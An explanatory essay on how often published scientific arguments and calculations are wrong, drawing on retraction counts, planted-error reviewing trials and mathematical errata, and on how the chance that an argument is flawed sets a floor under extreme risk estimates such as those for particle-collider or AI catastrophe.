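# How often published scientific arguments and calculations are wrong, and what that implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

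## How a record of past errors becomes a prior

Researchers in several fields have counted cases in which published scientific work turned out to be wrong. These include withdrawn papers, gaps in proofs that mathematicians had accepted for years, experiments that gave a different result when repeated, and safety calculations that left out something engineers learned about only from an accident. Writers on catastrophic risk use these counts as evidence of how likely a new argument is to be wrong, even if no one has yet found a flaw in it. This matters most for arguments that conclude with an extreme probability, such as a tiny chance that a physics experiment destroys the Earth, or a very low or very high chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

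In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report in which experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. They think a reader who finds no mistake in the report would still be naïve to believe that figure, because it assumes the experts' argument is sound, and experts are fallible. Among a billion reports that looked this solid, many would have a hidden flaw. The reader therefore also needs an estimate of how often such reports are wrong, which the report itself cannot provide. If even one in a thousand is wrong, a hidden flaw is a million times as likely as the disaster is by the experts' estimate.

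That second number is a *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it. Here the claim is that this report contains a serious flaw, and the specific evidence is whatever a close check would find. The obvious source for the prior is a *base rate* of error, the share of arguments in a stated class that contain an error of a stated severity. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 old safety reports had a flaw that invalidated them. The base rate is then 5%, and the 1,000 reports are the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the reader takes a rate for the new case.

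Why should a tally of old cases fix anyone's confidence about a new one? The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an answer in 1926, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Ramsey imagined a person with the habit of concluding, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome, and asked how confident this person had best be about any given one. Ramsey's answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. A reader with the habit of trusting reports that look watertight is in much the same position. Philosophers call the formal version the Principle of Direct Probability:

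P(A | relative frequency of A = x) = x

Someone who knows that a fraction x of the cases in a suitable class have feature A should believe to degree x that the next case has it, provided they know nothing more specific about that case. Once somebody has found a sign error on page 12 of a paper, for example, readers should no longer use the base rate to estimate whether that paper contains an error.

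Evidence about a particular report moves the prior up or down. In an invented example, the prior chance of a serious flaw is 1%, and a checker catches 60% of serious flaws and never objects to a sound report. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 have a serious flaw, and 40 of those pass the check along with all 9,900 sound ones. Passing the check therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to 40 in 9,940, or about 0.4%.

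The harder problem is choosing the class. The encyclopedia article uses its author's own probability of living to 80 as an example. He is a male, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and most of these classes have different survival rates. A safety report likewise belongs with physics papers, with long calculations, and with documents whose authors want the project to go ahead. A narrower class has members more like the case in hand, but fewer of them, and a class of one can only have a rate of 0 or 1.

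The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that probabilities for single cases are meaningless, and that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to an individual person. On that view, nobody could have a prior for one particular report. The objection no longer applies if a probability is a degree of belief, because past frequencies can then be evidence for the belief without being identical to it. But people still have to judge which class of past cases to use, and two careful people can choose differently.

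### Three grades of error

Errors also differ in how much they damage an argument, and some do no damage at all. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, mentions a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far data depart from what a hypothesis predicts) that was printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07. Nothing else in the analysis depended on the misprint.

An argument with a serious flaw can't support its main conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives the example of Isaac Newton, who offered two proofs of the correct answer to a probability problem. His first proof, which enumerated the cases, was correct, but his second, more abstract one was totally wrong, and readers missed this for more than 250 years.

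With a false conclusion, the main claim is wrong. The mathematicians Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1990, and a 1998 paper by Carlos Simpson indicated that it might contain a mistake. Voevodsky confirmed in 2013 that the theorem was false. In the Nautilus article *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, he said that the two had proved it in all the difficult cases but had never bothered to check the simple one, where it fails.

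An error's grade depends on more than its size. The same commentary points out that if the misprinted 1.70 had been a relative risk (the ratio of the rates of harm in two groups), readers would have seen a 70% increase instead of a 7% one, and someone might have used that figure in a policy analysis.

For a risk estimate, the errors that matter are serious flaws in the argument, whether or not the conclusion is also false. A theorem with a broken proof may be fairly safe, since other mathematicians can often prove it another way. But a probability of one in a billion usually has no support except the argument that produced it. A century without the disaster doesn't help, because one would expect that even if the probability were one in a hundred. If the argument fails, the reader is left with whatever could be said about the danger beforehand. How often conclusions survive the loss of their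 arguments helps determine how much to worry once an argument has failed.

### Why a count of known errors runs low

An error enters the public record only if somebody finds it and somebody then announces it. Both steps lose a great many.

Medical journals have tested how well reviewers find errors by planting some in manuscripts and sending them out for review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three such trials. In one, 221 reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% of them found none. In another, 203 reviewers found on average roughly three of ten major errors, and 68% overlooked a mismatch between the paper's conclusions and its own results. In the largest, 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses improved this only modestly. Reviewers of ordinary papers seldom have the data or computer code they would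 need to check the most important parts of an analysis, even if they had the time.

Errors also survive because readers trust the author. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein keeps a list of published "proofs" that failed. It includes Voevodsky's remark that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct.

Software now does some of this reading, and does it better than the reviewers in those trials, but it still misses errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, with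 planted errors graded from subtle to blatant, and almost every system found more of the blatant ones. Obvious errors are therefore probably overrepresented among the errors on record.

Journals also don't always act when someone finds an error. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, followed 14,290 papers in which readers had alleged errors or misconduct on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Journals had issued a public notice (a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction, which is the formal withdrawal of a paper) for 21.5% of them, and for 19.2% of those with complaints about flawed methods. PubPeer does not verify complaints, so some of these papers presumably deserved no notice, and the response rate for real errors should be higher. Retractions came on average 541 days after the comment, so the count misses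 some that are still to come, and recent papers look more reliable than they are.

*The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) covers research on RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. It reports that the journal *Oncotarget* had published 2,225 papers in the field, of which it had retracted 16, while 353 had drawn comments from readers. Counting retractions would give an error rate of 0.7%, and counting papers with comments would give 16%, but neither is the rate of serious flaws.

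### From the count to the true rate

The two losses multiply:

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance that a detected error is publicly recorded

The true rate is the observed rate divided by the other two terms. In a hypothetical field, journals retract three of 10,000 published papers for serious flaws. If readers detect one in four serious flaws, and journals retract one in five of the papers with detected flaws, then journals retract one in 20 of all seriously flawed papers. The three retractions therefore imply 60 flawed papers, so the true rate is 0.6%, compared with an observed rate of 0.03%.

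The answer depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody has observed. If one flaw in five ended in retraction, the field would have 15 flawed papers; if one in 100 did, it would have 300, or 3%. The count of three retractions is also small. The usual 95% interval for the long-run average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which widens the estimate of 60 flawed papers to a range of 12 to 175. The one-in-four detection rate is close to what reviewers achieved in the first planted-error trial, but a reviewer reads a manuscript once, while a famous paper gets thousands of readers over the years and an obscure one may get hardly any.

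Researchers can also measure detection without planting errors, by having two people read the same text separately. The mathematician George Pólya suggested that if one proofreader finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, then the total number e is roughly ab/c. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives the reasoning. If the readers catch errors with probabilities p and q, then a is about pe and b is about qe. If they also work independently, c is about pqe, so ab/c is about e. For example, if one reader finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

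The formula's weak point is its assumption that readers find errors independently. If two readers both notice the blatant errors and both miss the subtle ones, their findings will overlap too much and the formula will give too low a total. Errors that no available method can catch are a worse problem. No system would have counted Litvak's seven omissions, and multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. For this reason Ord and colleagues treat a field's retraction rate as a lower bound on its rate of serious flaws.

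A count can also be too high if it includes alleged errors that nobody has confirmed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers on AI. Human readers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of planted mistakes (its recall). If natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the 60 papers would contain about 440 mistakes (263 divided by 0.6). Most of the confirmed mistakes were small, though, and the human readers put only 86 of them in the more substantive group.

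Readers should therefore check what counted as an error in any published error rate. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined the published corrections to 127 articles on clinical trials and found 38 errors in them. Only six were major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions. A prior for serious flaws should start from those six errors.

How hard anyone looked for errors matters as much. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) examined 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, one of the few reviewers for the journal *Mathematical Reviews* who read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error. Counting published corrections would have given a far lower figure, since mathematicians publish corrections for few of their errors.

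Of the 84 reviews in Lamport's sample, 28 (33%) reported a failed argument. Eleven of those (13% of the sample) reported that the result itself was incorrect, and the others found fault only with the proof. The 33% is therefore the appropriate rate to use in a prior for whether an argument is sound.

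## Why the chance of a flawed argument limits how low a risk estimate can go

A reader who has chosen a rate for serious flaws still has to combine it with the report's risk estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord argued for doing this in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a 2008 blog post about the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had calculated a very small chance that this particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, but Ord pointed out that they had assumed their theories were correct. Physicists in the 1880s, who trusted Newton's mechanics, would have seen no chance of an experiment curving space and time. In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Anders Sandberg called the point "simple but important" but added that it was not clear what the right kind of estimate would be. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand worked out an answer in the paper they released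 as a preprint in 2008 and published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

Their argument begins with a distinction between two probabilities. Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument in the report is sound". A risk report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the overall probability of X. Authors can allow for errors in parts of their argument, for instance by establishing a step in two ways. But they can't fully allow for the chance that the whole argument is flawed, because that would take a further argument about the first one.

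The next premise is that this chance, P(¬A), is above zero (the sign ¬ means "not"). The catastrophe can then happen either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed. These cases cover everything and don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

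P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Since P(X|A)P(A) can't be negative, leaving it out gives a lower limit:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The right-hand side is the *floor*, the lowest the overall probability can be, however small the number in the report. This follows from elementary probability theory. People can still dispute whether the floor is high enough to matter, which depends on the two values that go into it.

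Ord and colleagues apply this to their one-in-a-billion report, with a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. The reader expects the catastrophe to be unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The overall probability is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader's overall probability is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. The overall probability would hardly change if the experts refined their analysis until it gave one in a trillion, or even if they concluded that the catastrophe was impossible.

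The correction matters only when the estimate is extreme and the stakes are high. With the same two values, a 10% risk would become 9.99%. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, but few people would commission a study over an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

The value of 10⁻³ for P(¬A) started as a supposition. Ord and colleagues checked it against a 2007 study by Cokol and colleagues of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 of these papers. Cokol's group used a statistical model to estimate what the rate would be if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and got a range of one in 1,000 to one in 100. Since retractions miss many serious flaws, Ord and colleagues concluded that P(¬A) is probably above one in 1,000. This lower bound is fairly rough, because the count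 includes retractions for misconduct, which their analysis otherwise sets aside, and because, as they acknowledge, physics may have fewer errors than more applied fields.

### Theory, model and calculation

A single value for P(¬A) covers very different kinds of failure. Engineers often separate uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the numbers they put into it, but this leaves out arithmetic mistakes and errors in the background science. Ord and colleagues therefore divide an argument into its theory (T), model (M) and calculations (C). To estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity and a model that specifies the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies and which other planets to include. Then they have to compute the orbit correctly.

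The theory and the model only have to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but it is adequate for most asteroid orbits and useless for the orbits of electrons. An adequate theory doesn't guarantee an adequate model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the relevant physics but left out of their model a reaction that produced most of the energy.

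The rules of probability give P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C|M,T). Ord and colleagues then assume that a calculation is as likely to be correct whether or not the theory and model are adequate, so the last factor becomes plain P(C):

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance of being adequate, and the calculations a 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is the product, 98.4%. The chance that the argument is flawed, P(¬A), is then 1.6%. Most of that 1.6% comes from the model, so rechecking the arithmetic would not help much.

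"Probing the Improbable" doesn't assume that theory and model are independent. Its example is Lord Kelvin, who estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about. A geologist who left it out today would have a bad model, but in Kelvin's time the gap was in the theory, and it made the model wrong too.

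The assumption that errors in the calculation are independent of errors in the model may not hold in practice. Whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on what the numbers refer to, but the same people usually build the model and do the sums, and people in a hurry will do both badly. A realistic model may also need far more computing than a crude one, which gives more chances for a mistake. And when programmers replace a smooth equation with values on a grid, it isn't clear whether a resulting error belongs to the model or to the calculation.

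Suppose careful teams write nine in ten reports, and have a 0.1% chance of a modelling error and a 0.1% chance of a calculation error. Hurried teams write the rest, and have a 10% chance of each. Overall, each kind of error affects 1.09% of reports. If the two kinds were independent across all reports, 2.17% of reports would contain at least one error, and the true share is 2.08%. Assuming independence makes little difference here, and it can never change P(¬A) much when errors are rare. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances or fall below the largest of them, so with three chances of similar size, the estimate is off by a factor of three at most.

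Whether calculation and modelling errors are linked matters once somebody finds one. In the invented case, a reader who finds a calculation error should raise the chance of a modelling error from about 1% to 9%, because the calculation error suggests that the team was hurried. If the two kinds of error were independent, that chance would stay at 1%.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

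If the report is flawed, the true risk could also be lower than one in a billion. But Ord and colleagues argue that practically any other value of P(X|¬A) will be higher, because there is almost no room below such a small number.

Scott Alexander gives a fuller answer in the 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it has to allow for errors such as a bug in the program or a staff member swapping the candidates' names when publishing the result, which happen more than once in a billion times. A person who discards the model because of a bug goes back to what they believed before seeing it, about 50% for a two-candidate race, even though the bug might have hidden an even higher chance of victory.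 Similarly, if a stranger reported that an angel had announced the same odds in a vision, nobody would accept them just because the angel was as likely to be too low as too high.

This gives a simple rule for how far an argument can push a probability down. If the argument makes the risk practically zero when it is sound, and leaves the reader's prior unchanged when it is flawed, then

P(X) ≈ P(¬A) × prior

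A person who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can use it to lower their estimate by a factor of 100 at most, however small a probability the argument gives. Alexander quotes a creationist who put the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The calculation assumes that the parts come together purely at random, which isn't how evolution works. The arithmetic may well be right, but the creationist didn't allow for the chance that the calculation was irrelevant.

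The rule also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 20% chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is about 92%.

### Whether the method proves too much

More work can make a risk acceptable even though no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. The remaining doubt is tolerable once the lower limit it sets on the risk estimate is small compared with the stakes.

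A related worry is that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. The paper's answer is that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel. This is a good answer, but it means that a reader needs some reason to think a flaw in the report would make going ahead more dangerous, because a decision depends on the difference between the risk of going ahead and the risk of holding back. A commenter on *When Not to Use Probabilities*, a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, asked about the chance that the collider would *save* the world, perhaps through something physicists learned from it. For a known hazard with a proposed mechanism, the chances of destroying and saving the world are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the comparison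 still has to include both.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's figure at face value. In the earlier example this gives

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the figure in the report. The larger number dominates the average. A reader would have to be 99.9% sure that the method was wrong before the answer came back to within a factor of two of the original one in a billion.

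*Advancing Certainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubt about a model needs reasons like any other belief. On this view, past scientific mistakes are a poor reason for doubt once people understand them and have stopped making them. Nobody would now leave radioactive heat out of a calculation of the Earth's age, as Kelvin did, so his error shouldn't count for much against a modern geologist. That seems right for mistakes people know about. But a base rate of error is itself a reason for doubt, and it is meant to cover the mistakes nobody has found yet. The objection mainly supports taking that rate from recent, well-checked work instead of from the whole history of science.

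### What is left when an argument fails

The weakest part of the argument is P(X|¬A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument about it is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult component to estimate and admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. The floor is proportional to it, so a poor guess here can undo everything else. For a report that gives one in a billion, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the results are:

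| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Floor | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a billion |

By the last row the floor has vanished for practical purposes, and the reader may as well use the report's own figure.

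A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. The reader can still judge the risk from how often similar activities have gone wrong, what other reasons there are to expect safety, and how strange the mechanism would have to be. P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is an average over all the ways the argument could fail, and some of them would barely change the risk. Suppose nine in ten possible flaws, once corrected, would leave the risk below one in a million. The remaining one in ten would leave physicists with no idea how the mechanism behaves, so the reader would put the risk at 1%. The average is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the rarer kind of flaw. To estimate P(X|¬A), it helps to ask which single mistake would leave physicists that ignorant.

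Yudkowsky describes this problem in *When Not to Use Probabilities*. He would have been more alarmed by a lottery device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he also thought he couldn't make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He did not resolve the inconsistency. A commenter came close by pointing out that physicists' theories are quite likely to be wrong, but much less likely to be wrong "in just such a way" that the Earth is destroyed. The second point concerns P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Many of the million well-supported statements would be false if there were any flaw in the reasoning behind them, so their failures are weak evidence about a statement that only a very particular flaw could make false.

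P(X|¬A) is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Concluding that it must be tiny for any exotic disaster requires another argument, which could also be flawed. Experts usually write safety reports because somebody had a reason to suspect a danger, so the prior probability of disaster should be higher than it would be for an everyday object such as a pencil.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked out what happens if one assumes the worst. In Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an expert believes that a protection system fails on no more than a fraction y of the occasions when it is needed, with a remaining doubt of x. In the worst case the system fails a fraction y of the time if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The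 chance of failure on a given occasion is then

x + (1 − x)y = x + y − xy

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X|¬A) set to 1. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful by itself, but it soon improves with experience of the system. An expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.0005 can at first guarantee only that its chance of failure is at most about 0.0105. After 50 uses without a failure, the bound falls to 0.00057, because a system that always failed would have failed by then. People assessing a new kind of catastrophe usually have no comparable record of trials, so they have to rely much more on judgement.

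### When a tiny probability is reasonable

Lotteries show that a probability estimate can sometimes be very low even if the argument behind it may be flawed. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander argues that doubt about how the lottery works shouldn't raise it. The draw may be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so P(X|¬A) is also about one in a billion and the overall probability stays the same. Alexander allows one exception, which is that the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. If the chance of that were more than one in a billion, it would account for most of Bob's chance of "winning".

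If a calculation is wrong, the estimate should return to the prior. Commenters on *Advancing Certainty* used a lottery to show what happens if one forgets this. People who buy tickets almost never win, so a gambler who has miscalculated the odds should still expect to lose. A gambler who allows a one in a thousand chance of having miscalculated, and treats a miscalculation as a win, would see any ticket with a large enough jackpot as a bargain.

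A small probability is much easier to defend when it comes from dividing the possibilities among many similar outcomes than when it comes from a long chain of reasoning. Everyday evidence can also quickly overcome a small probability. Xu's *Strong Evidence Is Common* gives the example of a stranger who says his name is Mark Xu. Fewer than one person in a million has that name, yet after hearing him say it, listeners would bet at 20 to one that it is on his driving licence. His statement has shifted the odds by a factor of about 20 million.

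For claims that do depend on reasoning, Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty* proposes a demanding test. Being 99.99% sure of a claim implies that one could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible for "2 + 2 = 4" but not for "53 is a prime number". The essay refers to an anecdote from de Blanc (2008) in which someone agrees to pay $100 if 7 is not prime, and then accepts the same bet on one number after another. He turns down 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepts 51 and loses, because 51 is 3 × 17.

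A 2013 reply, *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, makes the fair objection that the man lost because he had become careless. Anyone can check that 53 is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, since a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. Someone making 10,000 statements in a row would soon stop checking so carefully, so their error rate would overstate the chance of error in a single statement checked with care. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class. A four-step check that anyone can repeat belongs in a different class from a safety report with dozens of steps, and giving both the same P(¬A) would be a mistake.

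### Adding another argument

If a reader has two arguments for safety, and either is enough if it is sound, the floor depends on the chance that both are flawed. Suppose each puts the catastrophe at one in a billion, each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if both are. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail together one time in a million:

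10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

The floor has fallen from one in a million to one in a billion. Now suppose that when one argument is flawed, the other is flawed one time in ten:

10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The extra argument still helps, but it lowers the floor by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

Before a reactor or an aircraft goes into service, regulators ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that it is safe. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives an example in which engineers run a protection system 4,603 times without a failure. If the tests resemble real use, this gives them 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If they are only 99% sure that the tests resemble real use, and assume the worst otherwise, their doubt about the failure rate rises from 1% to almost 2%.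 More tests of the same kind could never bring that doubt below 1%, so they might want a second line of support, or "leg", such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Developers of advanced AI are beginning to write safety cases too, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses how to express confidence in them as a probability.

A second leg adds less confidence the more often the assumptions behind both legs are false together. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two statistical legs, each with a 10% chance that its assumptions are false and a 10% doubt that remains even if they are true. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 89.1% if both sets of assumptions are false 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent, and 85.5% if both are false 5% of the time. If the assumptions are only ever false together, two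 legs give 81%, the same as one.

Engineers should expect some correlation, because finding that one assumption is false suggests that they don't understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the other. Legs can also share a source of error. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an argument in which one leg relies on testing and the other on a proof. The proof is only as good as the written specification of what the program should do. The tests need some way of judging whether each output is right, and if the specification is wrong, that judgement is probably wrong too. In a case Littlewood and Wright consider plausible, adding the proof cuts the doubt by two thirds.

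Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a second leg to an argument can reduce confidence even when all the new leg's evidence is favourable, though they take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems. It could happen when a complicated program is surprisingly easy to prove correct. An engineer may then suspect that the specification left out the hard parts, and so have less trust in the tests that relied on it.

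## What retractions and corrections count

Ord and colleagues checked their value for P(¬A), the chance that an argument is flawed, against a count of retractions. But a journal can retract a paper for reasons that have little to do with whether its argument is sound, and can leave a flawed argument in print for decades.

A retraction usually starts when a reader, a co-author or a university tells a journal's editor that something is wrong with a paper. The editor asks the authors to explain, and may ask their university to investigate, since journals can't demand to see a laboratory's notebooks. The editor or publisher then decides whether to retract the paper, which the authors sometimes request themselves. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of fraud or an honest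 mistake. It also recommends retraction for plagiarism, for publishing the same work twice and for manipulated peer review. If only a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is misleading, it recommends a correction.

For *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, Grieneisen and Zhang (2012) obtained 4,232 retraction notices, and about one in six did not identify who decided to retract the article.

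Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, measured the delay between publication and retraction for 2,047 biomedical papers. The average was 33 months, with 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Some of that drop is an artefact, because the sample was gathered in 2012 and could include a paper from 2010 only if its journal had retracted it within about two years. Still, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found a large drop over a longer period, from a median of about 21 years for retracted papers published in 1992 to about two years for those from the last decade.

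Researchers often keep citing a paper after it has been retracted. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, call such papers zombies. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) add "vampire" articles, which escape correction or retraction despite repeated evidence that nobody can reproduce their findings. Vampires matter more for estimating an error rate, because counts of retractions and corrections leave them out. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher whose work had come under scrutiny. Journals had retracted 23 of them, attached some other notice to 79, and left the remaining 70 without any warning.

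### Rates and their denominators

Between 2000 and 2010, annual retractions grew tenfold, from about 40 to about 400, while the number of papers grew by 40%. These figures come from Oransky and Marcus (2016), who founded Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. By 2016 the annual total was close to 700, or about five in every 10,000 papers.

Totals have since risen much further. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) counted over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, more than 9,000 in 2024 and more than 5,000 in the first eight months of 2025. The retraction rate depends on which papers are in the denominator. Venturini's group found about 31,000 retracted works among 107 million in OpenAlex, a very large open index of publications. Zhou's group found about 46,000 among 42 million in Web of Science, a more selective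 index. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024) used PubMed, the biomedical index that includes MEDLINE.

| Papers counted | Retracted per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| MEDLINE (Cokol and colleagues) | 0.63 |
| PubMed, 1999–2022 (Furuse) | 6 |
| OpenAlex, 1992–2021 (Venturini and colleagues) | 3 |
| OpenAlex, 2021 only (Venturini and colleagues) | 12 |
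| Web of Science, 2000–2024 (Zhou and colleagues) | 11 |
| Web of Science, 2022 only (Zhou and colleagues) | 41 |

The highest rate in the table is 65 times the lowest, though all of them are supposed to measure how often journals withdraw papers. Estimates for recent years also change. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the annual rate passed 0.2% in 2022, but they later found a rate of about 0.41% for papers published that year. They used a different database, and journals had had more time to retract papers.

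In the OpenAlex data, the share of papers that journals eventually retract doubled every 5.6 years from 1992 to 2021, a 36-fold increase. It is hard to believe that researchers became 36 times as likely to make a serious mistake, so most of the increase must come from more fraud or more effort to find it.

People who follow retractions closely tend to emphasise the second. Oransky, quoted in Bradford's article *Rising Retraction Rates*, compares the search for bad papers to cancer screening, because a disease looks rare until somebody tests for it. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee on 15 April 2026, Kate Travis, the managing editor of Retraction Watch, called the growing rate "a sign of progress", but added that retractions still take too long and happen less often than they should.

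In 2013 Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, argued that retractions had risen because journals had become more willing to retract. A response printed in Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) accepted much of this but pointed to a nearly tenfold rise in the percentage of articles retracted for fraud or suspected fraud. More fraud and better detection could both have contributed to the rise.

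Venturini and colleagues note that the share of *authors* with a retracted paper has grown almost exactly as fast as the share of papers, and think that editorial changes alone would struggle to explain this. I don't

 find this persuasive, because better detection would raise both figures together too. The same group concedes that it can't separate a change in misconduct from a change in detection.

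### Paper mills and mass retractions

Much of the recent increase comes from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manuscripts with fabricated or stolen data. Their customers are researchers whose careers depend on publication counts. Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe how measures such as the h-index, a score based on a researcher's papers and citations, have become goals in themselves. According to Bradford, paper mills produced 6,330 of the health and life-science papers that journals retracted between 2016 and 2025, just over a fifth of the total.

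A single publisher can change the retraction figures for all of science. After the publisher Wiley bought a smaller firm, Hindawi, it retracted about 11,000 papers, which caused the spike around 2023 that Retraction Watch showed to Congress. That number is equal to a fifth of the 55,000 retracted papers in the database Zhou's group used. In the OpenAlex data, two or three publishers account for half of the retracted papers from 2021.

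Retraction rates can differ just as much between journals. Among the 22 journals with the most retractions in Grieneisen and Zhang's survey, the share of papers retracted ranged from 0.02% to 5.62%, a ratio of 280 to one. Grieneisen and Zhang traced some of the highest rates to a single author or an editorial error. A base rate taken from one of these journals would mostly reflect whether a prolific fraudster had published there.

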